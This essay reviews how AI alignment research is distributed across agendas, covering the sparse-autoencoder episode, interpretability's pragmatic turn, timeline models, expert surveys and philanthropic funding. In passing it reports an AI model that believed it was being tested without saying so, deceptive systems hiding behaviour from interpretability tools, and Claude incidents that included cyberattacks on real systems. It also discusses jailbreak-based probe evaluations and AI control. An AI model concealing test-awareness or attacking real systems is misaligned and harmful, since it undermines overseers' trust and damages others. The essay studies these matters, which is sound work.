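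In October 2023 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to extract a large number of interpretable features from a small one-layer model whose median neuron had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team's index of its papers, lists a follow-up on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and notes that some of the features appeared relevant to safety. Anthropic also let the public talk to a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recommended this demonstration for getting an intuitive sense of what SAE features can do. The startup Goodfire also built on the method, and its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes training an SAE on an open model and labelling the features automatically.

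SAEs also suited people who needed quick results, because they could try a new design and measure whether it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Most studies relied on measures like this, and few compared SAEs rigorously with simpler methods, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which calls SAEs the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability over the previous year and a half.

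Such measures can mislead, because an SAE can reconstruct data well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real networks may not resemble the artificial data.

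### An early warning and a partial retraction

In August 2023, two months before Anthropic's first SAE paper, a critic complained that too many junior researchers were doing interpretability. Fourteen of the 16 final projects on that summer's ARENA course were on interpretability, and hackathons on it drew about three times as many people as those on other topics. The critic's main argument was that for almost any safety goal, some other method would probably work better. The critic also argued that even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous, because a feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun, and deception could arise from many harmless parts working together.

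A defender replied that nobody can judge novel research this way, because breakthroughs open up uses that people can't imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity, for example, before anyone understood it. The critic answered that one could defend any agenda with this argument, and that people can only choose between agendas by looking at the difficulties of each. The defender also thought interpretability was crowded mainly because no alternative looked as promising to people, and that detailed cases for other agendas would be the best way to change this. That last point was fair, since the critic had listed many alternatives but argued for few of them.

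Around the end of 2024 the critic reviewed the essay and retracted part of it. The critic was surprised that SAEs worked so well, because friends had tried the underlying idea without success, and admitted to having been too confident that nobody could list a model's features. The main objection remained, because the critic still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task. The critic also pointed out that an SAE might miss a hidden behaviour unless its training data included text that triggered it. Published results had therefore moved a prominent opponent towards SAEs only a few months before a leading team turned away from them.

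### DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful user requests, a task that people outside interpretability care about. Many of the requests included a jailbreak, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards.

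The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. The simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The SAE probes worked the same way but could use only one or a few features. The researchers expected this restriction to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

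The restriction didn't help. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Lost information was part of the problem, since a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations.

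The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. The team had learned from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed such clues from the data, which also stopped the linear probes from learning them. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results in this kind of data checking with simple methods that need no SAE.

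Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone wouldn't have made them change direction. They also cited other people's failures with probing, steering and the removal of unwanted knowledge, and argued that if SAEs were a big advance, convincing successes shouldn't be so hard to find. They lowered the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field was over-invested in it. The DeepMind test and the Kantamneni paper were not fully independent evidence, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

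The team couldn't tell why the SAEs had failed. The SAEs may have missed a concept that the model has, in which case better training might help. Or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, and even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task.

### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a broader change, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to trying to solve safety problems directly. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail. It says researchers can still follow their curiosity, but should set a time limit and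 then test their findings on a proxy task.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was being tested. In that study, simple steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

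One long-standing sceptic thanked Nanda for saying this openly, because "Most people pivot quietly", but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The sceptic had left interpretability out of an earlier survey of unsolved safety problems, and blamed its dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. So many readers disagreed that the sceptic asked them to mark the parts they rejected. One commenter accepted that people on the forum overvalue curiosity and theory compared with simple baselines, but defended close attention to exceptional people, arguing that a few have far more impact than everyone else.

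The sceptic was right early, but that doesn't mean everyone should have foreseen the outcome. The 2023 critic had similar doubts and became more hopeful after seeing SAEs work on a commercial model.

### Who moved

Researchers who turned away from SAEs mostly stayed in interpretability. Smith and colleagues planned to compare different versions of a model, study deliberately misaligned models and interpret models that reason before answering. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the probing paper, was at Anthropic by May 2026. The Anthropic paper *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the method learns by reconstruction, but it produces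 text instead of a list of features. The team used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus over the previous year from fully decomposing models into parts that people can understand to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate incidents in which Claude behaved badly, including cyberattacks on real systems. These are good reasons to do other work now, but they don't imply that decomposition had failed.

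Some people kept developing SAEs. In June 2026, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant. By October another project in the same fellowship was improving a different tool, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In November nuppal (2026, *Tracing Feature Circuits*) replaced the main components of GPT-2 with transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, to find out which features produce a given behaviour.

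Available counts can't show how many people left. Sparse coding had the most outputs of any interpretability agenda in Arb Research's 2025 review, but that review covers the year to the end of November 2025, and its first four months came before DeepMind's results. The count could have been high even if nobody had started an SAE project after March 2025. If every project takes six months, papers would still have appeared at the usual rate until the end of September, and the year's total would have fallen by only a sixth.

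The conference counts don't help either, because they group SAEs with other interpretability research. SAE research could have grown or shrunk within those totals. It would be more informative to take everyone who published an SAE paper in 2024 and look at what they published in 2026.

Training programmes seem to have changed sooner, or at least for other reasons. In the review from around the end of 2024, the critic was pleased that ARENA and MATS had already broadened what they offered. They did so before DeepMind's results, so disappointment with SAEs can't have been the main cause.

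### Reasons to stay

Researchers' existing skills are a weaker reason to stay with SAEs than one might expect. Someone who has spent a year training SAEs knows how to record and alter a model's internal activity, which is most of what they need to build probes or steer a model. They would have to learn much more to move to agent foundations. This may be why people who lost confidence in SAEs tended to choose another interpretability method.

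The trained SAEs are probably a stronger reason. Training an SAE takes most of the work and compute. Once a developer has released a set for an open model, as DeepMind did for Gemma 2, other people can use them with little further work or compute, even if training a new set would no longer be worthwhile.

SAEs also have uses where probes can't easily replace them, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. Smith and colleagues still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour and checking datasets. They also noted that Anthropic had found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, where the evidence may be scattered through a prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that it is reasonable to pursue a promising idea for a better SAE, as long as one doesn't assume that current SAEs are great. Researchers can disagree in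 good faith about how future SAEs will perform, since tests of existing ones can't settle the question.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the new standard. It argues that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model while competing with black-box methods that skip that work, so the research that survives is whatever improved a score, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. The essay also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and because the model that writes the descriptions can make things up.

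This is a reasonable worry about a field that judges everything by proxy tasks, but it is a poor defence of SAEs against DeepMind's results, because the linear probe that beat the SAEs also reads the model's internal activity.

### Back to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, challenged the original reason for building SAEs. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found the circuit they later used to introduce superposition. A car feature in an image model seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network stored it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says nothing in the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

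Almost no neurons made sense in the last layer of the same image model, InceptionV1. When Cammarata added architectural improvements that are now standard, keeping the model's size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Some neurons that seem to have several jobs have extended a single one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata concedes that it depends on what counts as a single job.

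Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic using a different method. They examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model was active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", which appears in the names of both the tool (John the Ripper) and the Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

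A model can be hard to understand even when individual neurons have clear jobs. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues kept only the most active 320 of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* on 23 open models, with the same limit on lost accuracy. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per word fragment as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions would mean examining far more neurons. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't know whether Goodfire's findings apply to company models with unpublished designs.

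In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with other methods on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which also tend to beat SAEs. Neurons need no training of their own, though, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap published this comparison on the same day as their general case for neurons, whereas almost a year and a half passed between Anthropic's first SAE paper and DeepMind's negative results. So at least these researchers were much quicker to check their method against simple alternatives.

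If Cammarata is right, the more damaging mistake came before the SAE boom, when researchers gave up on neurons largely because of a misread circuit, a problematic image model and weak tools. They then spent years building a substitute. Scientists in Zollman's simulation can similarly drop the better method after a run of poor results. The teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have now turned away from fully reverse engineering models, just as Cammarata, who helped start that work, has become more hopeful about it. Some researchers' slowness to leave may therefore be useful, because a discarded method can recover only if someone is still testing it.

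## Whether the present distribution is a mistake

An uneven distribution can be the right one, because agendas differ in their chances of working and in how many researchers can usefully work on them. Interpretability could have many times as many researchers as agent foundations and still have too few.

The answer also depends on what alignment research is for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three aims that are often called alignment: making AI systems do tasks reliably, giving them good social judgement, and avoiding an AI takeover. Progress on one may come at the expense of another. Someone who mainly wants reliable assistants could be content with the number of engineers tuning commercial chatbots, while someone worried about a takeover could want many of those engineers to work on something else.

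People who agree on an aim still need four estimates: each agenda's chance of working, the difference one more person would make, how often agendas fail for the same reason, and how much time is left. In the earlier example of shared credit, the first two were enough to calculate the best split, which was 57 people to 43. The other two can change the best split considerably.

### How much time is left

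Suppose a near-term agenda needs two years and has a 0.3 chance of working, while a long-term one needs ten years and has a 0.6 chance. Their results would be equally valuable, but worthless if they came after the first AI system that people can't correct. If that system has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and an even chance of arriving within *m* years, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). The chance of working in time is then 0.3 × 2^(−2/*m*) for the near-term agenda and 0.6 × 2^(−10/*m*) for the long-term one. These are equal when *m* is 8, and a smaller *m* favours the near-term agenda.

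The next table shows the best split of 100 people if returns diminish as they did in the credit example.

| Years to even odds (*m*) | Near-term value | Long-term value | Near-term people | Long-term people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.280 | 0.424 | 46 | 54 |
| 7 | 0.246 | 0.223 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 57 | 43 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.019 | 71 | 29 |

Short timelines favour near-term work, but cutting the expected timeline from 20 years to four moves only 11 people to it. The near-term agenda soon has most of the people it can use, so the next person is more useful elsewhere, even on an agenda that is unlikely to succeed. If each agenda could absorb two and a half times as many people, an expected timeline of two years would put everyone on near-term work.

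In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk estimated when there would be a 50% chance that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, but 22% said 2030 or earlier and 27% said after 2035. This spread shows that well-informed people disagree enough about timing to want different distributions, even if they agree about everything else. These aren't estimates of the deadline in the example, however, because such a system might still accept correction.

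Faster AI progress can also help long-term work. If AI systems cut the ten years to five without speeding up the near-term agenda, the near-term agenda is the better choice only when *m* is under three years. People who expect AI to automate much of mathematics soon therefore have less reason to abandon theory than their timelines alone suggest.

### Agendas that fail together

Suppose only one agenda needs to succeed, and the field already has one with a 50% chance of success. It can add either a similar agenda, also with a 50% chance, or an unusual one with a 30% chance. If the agendas succeed or fail independently, adding the similar one raises the overall chance to 75%, while adding the unusual one raises it to only 65%. But if the similar agenda rests on the same assumption as the original and fails whenever the original fails, adding it leaves the overall chance at 50%.

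A new agenda's value depends on how often it would work in the cases where the original has failed. Here the unusual agenda is the better addition if the similar one would work in fewer than 30% of those cases, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.4 between the original agenda and the similar one.

Most alignment researchers study current language models, so much of their work could fail together if later systems turn out to be very different. But two agendas can use the same models without sharing a weakness. AI control, for example, is meant to work when alignment training has failed. Theoretical agendas can also fail together, for instance if nobody ever builds anything like the agents they describe. Researchers have no track record from which to estimate how correlated these failures are.

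Neglecting an agenda does more harm when a developer needs several agendas to succeed. Suppose a safe system needs both a way to detect sabotage and a way to respond to it. Suppose also that 20 people have a 63% chance of solving either problem, as in the credit example, but that here the chance approaches 100% as more people are added. With 50 people on each problem, the chance of solving both is 84%. With 90 on one and 10 on the other, it is 39%.

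### What experts say they want

The most detailed ranking of research areas comes from a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and early March 2025. Respondents chose categories they knew about and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about areas within them. The first, for importance, was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second, for tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25.

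Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 21.25. Tests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked second, tests for deception and scheming third, and monitoring of AI agents fourth. Validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, with 17.5. Feature and circuit analysis, the core of mechanistic interpretability, ranked 60th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Its score of 10.86 was almost the same as the 10.96 for embedded agency, a central topic in agent foundations about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Respondents therefore rated one of the field's most popular kinds of research about as promising as one of its least popular. All of them answered before DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders.

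These ranks are very imprecise. Seven people rated the importance of circuit analysis and six rated its tractability, and they disagreed more than the raters of almost any other area. The standard error of its score is about 2.9, calculated from the published variances and treating the two averages as independent. The range within two standard errors of the score is about 5 to 17, which would place circuit analysis anywhere from 18th to second from last. Raters of interpretability validation agreed much more closely.

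The ranking also compares ratings from different groups of people. Specialists in multi-agent safety mostly rated multi-agent safety, and theorists mostly rated theory, so an area could rank highly because its own researchers were enthusiastic about it. The poor result for circuit analysis is therefore more striking, because its raters had chosen interpretability as something they knew about. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that, because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether respondents favored their own areas.

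A two-year budget puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage on tractability. It doesn't explain why embedded agency averaged only 3.55 on importance, since the importance question had no time limit. The lowest-ranked topics were theories of why deep learning works, such as how training settles on one solution among many, but only three people rated each.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report an older survey of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited respondents for AE Studio, mostly through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents were most enthusiastic about evals and interpretability, followed by practical work on current models (such as fine-tuning and removing deception), plans to have AI solve alignment, and lastly theory. Yet they generally thought that the field wasn't on track to solve alignment and that existing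 agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly.

These answers are compatible, since a researcher can consider interpretability the most promising agenda and still want the field to pursue a wider range. Berg and colleagues suspect that evals and interpretability are popular because progress on them is easy to measure and brings prestige, but AE Studio pursues neglected approaches itself and has an interest in that explanation. The survey can't show that the popular agendas deserved their popularity, because many respondents had presumably chosen those agendas themselves, and about 60% of respondents had been involved in alignment for less than two years.

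Respondents also accurately predicted one another's preferences among agendas. This is evidence against the idea that most researchers privately favoured theory and kept quiet because they thought they were alone in that view.

More recent surveys show some doubt about interpretability and about technical research in general. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to be compassionate, polled forum users and a panel of 14 researchers. Among the forum users, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems could hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. Agreeing doesn't imply that fewer people should work on interpretability, since someone might want more research because current tools are easy to fool.

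At the February 2026 summit, respondents could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14 options, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents as a whole leaned slightly against putting more resources into the risk of misaligned AI taking over, but those who expected advanced AI by 2032 leaned the other way. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos promoting some of the popular answers. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Respondents compared alignment with other work and did not rank the agendas within it.

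Expert statements without rankings are less useful for judging a distribution. Casper and Mindermann drew on earlier reports, then revised their draft over several rounds with a steering committee and conference participants to find points of broad agreement. That is a sensible way to list worthwhile research, but a poor way to identify a small, widely doubted agenda that might work if everything else fails.

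### Where staffing and priorities differ

The next table compares the ranks in the 2025 expert survey with two of the earlier counts. The categories match only roughly because the survey divided research more finely.

| Agenda | Closest survey area | Rank of 76 | 2025 headcount (FTEs) | Papers at three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evals | Deception and scheming tests | 3 | 100 | 89 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying methods | 13 | 122 (all interpretability) | 657 (all interpretability) |
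| AI control | Control of untrusted models | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Scalable oversight | Debate | 32 | no figure | 164 |
| Agent foundations | Embedded agency | 59 | 8 | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness to perturbations | 65 | no figure | 298 |
| Alignment training | Training on AI feedback | 69 | no category | 457 |

Evals ranked high and had many people working on them, though few conference papers. Agent foundations ranked low and had few people. Interpretability ranked high or low depending on the kind, so the survey supports moving people from circuits to validation more than it supports shrinking the whole agenda. The DeepMind team later moved roughly in that direction when it switched to proxy tasks.

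Few people worked on AI control relative to its rank, although companies have since added teams. Multi-agent safety is probably the clearest case of neglect. All of its areas ranked in the top 30, yet Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to mid-2024. The specialists who rated it may have been biased, but companies also have an obvious reason to neglect interactions between models, because each company looks after its own.

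Adversarial robustness and alignment training have the opposite pattern, with many papers and low ranks. That doesn't necessarily mean too many people work on them, because the tractability question was about an extra $10 million, and companies already spend heavily on training to improve their products. A philanthropist could therefore reasonably give nothing to an agenda even if it deserves a large staff.

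If the field were distributed perfectly, one more researcher would contribute the same amount to any agenda. The survey's scores don't measure that contribution, so their range, from 4.67 to 21.25, isn't strong evidence of a mistake. Each score is the product of two levels of agreement, and a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the benefit of a score of 10. The scores are more useful for choosing where to look for neglected work than for deciding how many people to move.

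### Crowding in other sciences

Studies of older sciences can show whether popular topics and famous researchers hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still doing research. It compares changes in 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with changes in 31,142 matched subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. This separates the effect of a death from the normal rise and decline of a topic.

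After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by almost 9%, and those that ended up among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield. They worked on its central topics but drew on different earlier research.

Stars had hardly ever blocked outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review government grants, and another three had edited journals. The rise was larger after the deaths of the most eminent scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Entry also seemed weaker where a subfield was tightly knit or the star's collaborators were influential, though many of those differences were statistically uncertain.

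The median subfield had about 58 papers at the time of the death, so the subfields resemble individual alignment agendas more than the whole field. Someone with a different idea about circuits might similarly hesitate to compete with a famous interpretability team. But the total number of papers in the affected subfields rose by only about 5%, which could easily be chance. The study therefore provides evidence that leaders influence which ideas a subfield pursues, but little evidence about whether a subfield has too many people.

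Alignment differs from the life sciences. Outsiders already write most safety papers at the main conferences, so they don't seem afraid to enter. The authors also warn against applying their results to fields with a different pattern of collaboration. In the life sciences, outsiders' extra papers took about five years to make up for those the collaborators no longer wrote, so a field with a deadline in the early 2030s can't rely on a change of leadership to correct its mistakes.

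Johan Chu and James Evans also suggest, in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), that large fields may get stuck with their existing classics. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When a field publishes a great many papers each year, new papers are less likely to disrupt earlier work. They also rarely become highly cited, and the few that do don't build up attention gradually. This is probably because nobody can read everything, so people fall back on papers that everyone else already knows.

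Alignment doesn't look stuck in this way yet. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, which is few by the standards of a large science. The first paper on emergent misalignment became well known within months, and sparse autoencoders went from the leading method to a disputed one in about a year and a half. The risk of getting stuck will grow if the number of papers keeps doubling. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans also concede that a field's age might explain both its size and its fixed set of classics. On that explanation, a small field tries various directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then help it grow, so a young field could benefit from some of the agreement that slows an old one.

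Evidence about one approach can also discourage people from trying others. For example, ten researchers might each need the best result they can get from one short project. An untested method is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and 2 otherwise, or 2.8 on average. With no published results, each researcher tries a different method, and the chance that at least one finds a method worth 10, which everyone can then use, is 65%. If someone first publishes a method worth 3, all ten adopt it because 3 is more than 2.8, and nobody finds a method worth 10. A published method worth only 1 would do no harm, because the researchers would avoid it and still try untested methods.

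So fairly good results are the most likely to stop exploration. Interpretability has many of these, along with tutorials from which a newcomer can roughly predict what a ten-week project will produce. But the example depends on projects being short. Someone with several years of funding would often do better to try an untested method first and return to the known one if it failed.

### What concentration makes possible

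Researchers who work on the same agenda can share tools. Suppose a software package takes two engineers a year to build and saves each user a month. It saves as much time as it took to build once it has 24 users, so an agenda with eight people can't justify building one, but interpretability has enough researchers to justify several. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports a similar judgement from a related field. Fourteen workshop participants scored priorities for protecting AI systems, and seven other experts assessed how hard each would be to carry out. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective priorities were shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents, and the field lacked common tools of this kind.

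Researchers working on larger agendas also find errors sooner. DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders were more convincing because others had also gotten poor results, and someone soon repeated one of Goodfire's tests of neurons. When only two theorists work on an agenda, each may be the only person able to check the other's proofs, and a mistake that seems natural to both can go unnoticed for years.

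The deaths of eminent scientists also provide some evidence for these benefits. Their former collaborators published a fifth less in the affected subfields, and the decline persisted, so a group around a strong leader had evidently been producing work that its members didn't continue alone. Azoulay and colleagues can't tell whether that work was better than what outsiders later contributed, but a field that broke up its largest groups to increase variety would probably lose some work of this kind.

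Many of these benefits level off as an agenda grows. The twentieth team to use a software package adds little to the case for building it, and a result that five teams have replicated hardly needs a sixth replication. Some of the benefits also reach other agendas, since control researchers can use interpretability tools without joining an interpretability team. Extra people are therefore likely to help most in agendas that still have too few researchers to share tools or check one another's work. Moving seven suitable people from interpretability to agent foundations would have cut interpretability's 2025 headcount by 6% and nearly doubled that of agent foundations. The survey ranks don't show that theory deserves the extra people, but a group of 15 could test that more convincingly than a group of eight.

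## What grants follow, and whether they can redirect researchers

A funder can offer to pay interpretability researchers to take up agent foundations, but no one can order them to. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder outside the AI companies. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, 72% of the $554 million given by the eleven funders listed.

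| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Six others | 29 | at least 50 |

Many of these figures are guesses. They cover policy as well as technical work, leave out government funding, and count some money twice when one funder gives through another.

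Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Estimates of the share that pays for alignment research vary with who classifies the grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million, a fourteenth of the $168 million. The 2026 genealogy of the field found about $28 million for technical safety in 2024.

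Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. It changed its name that year partly to reflect its growing number of donors, but about four-fifths of the money still came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

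In the 2026 count of conference papers, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and only ten credit the next most credited philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund. But those 120 are about 5% of the safety papers whose full text the compilers could check. The count misses some indirect support, such as when a fellow thanks MATS but not its funders. Even so, Coefficient Giving dominates safety philanthropy much more clearly than it dominates safety research.

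### One funder's judgement

A dominant funder can narrow a field without meaning to, because its staff find it easier to judge work they already know. Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of approving a good but unusual proposal. If an applicant can ask five funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If all five ask the same experts for advice, the chance may stay close to 20%. Having more funders also gives bad proposals more chances to be funded.

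But a dominant funder can deliberately widen the field. In the credit example, researchers stayed on the crowded approach because moving would have helped the field more than it helped them. A funder who pays for work on both approaches benefits if either succeeds, and so has a reason to consider what one more person would add to each. A small funder who wants credit for a breakthrough may prefer the crowded approach, just as the researchers do.

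One funder can also let several people help decide where its money goes. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes a programme that distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy. FAR.AI considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it can't evaluate many applications. This gives more people a say, though their contacts probably aren't very different. Manifund, a platform whose regrantors decide independently, made 234 grants with about $6 million in 2025, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving's 226 grants averaged about $1.8 million. Small grants let many people try an idea for a few months, but they can't support a research group for years.

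If the forecasts in the table are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56% in 2026. But much of the new money depends on AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next wave of safety philanthropy to two stock-market listings. More donors would do little to diversify the field if they shared the companies' views about which research is promising.

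### Whether money leads attention

The genealogy compares grants with papers. For each agenda *i*, its compiler divided the number of papers found by keyword search, *P*ᵢ, by the number one would expect from its grants, *M*ᵢ, if every agenda produced papers at the field's average rate per dollar:

*R*ᵢ = *P*ᵢ / (*M*ᵢ × average papers per dollar)

A ratio above 1 means an agenda has more papers than its grants would predict. Interpretability has a ratio of about 37, the highest of any agenda, and only $1.04 million in grants. It would need about $38 million to have an average ratio.

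The $1.04 million includes only itemised grants that the compiler assigned to interpretability. It excludes university salaries and the company salaries that fund much of the work. It also excludes interpretability research by fellows whose programmes count as fieldbuilding, the largest category at $326 million. The 122 FTEs listed under interpretability in the 2025 headcount would cost about $24 million a year, assuming $200,000 each.

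The compiler counted venture capital separately because investors expect a return. Adding the $50 million that Goodfire alone had raised to interpretability's grants, while keeping the field's average the same, lowers the ratio from 37 to about 0.75. Also counting the other $218 million of venture capital, most of which went to AI security companies, would lower the field's average number of papers per dollar and bring interpretability's ratio back up to roughly 1. The ratio of 37 is therefore evidence that philanthropists gave few grants labelled interpretability, not that the agenda lacked money.

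Agent foundations and scalable oversight have ratios below 1, so their grants were large for the number of papers found. The search found hardly any agent foundations papers from before 2024, because the term is newer than the work it describes, so the low ratio doesn't show that theorists are well funded.

The order of events is more informative, but it varies by agenda. The genealogy lists no itemised grants for evals before 2024, then about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. METR and Apollo Research already existed, so this money followed an established agenda. (Someone must have paid those organisations earlier, so the zero also reflects gaps in the data.)

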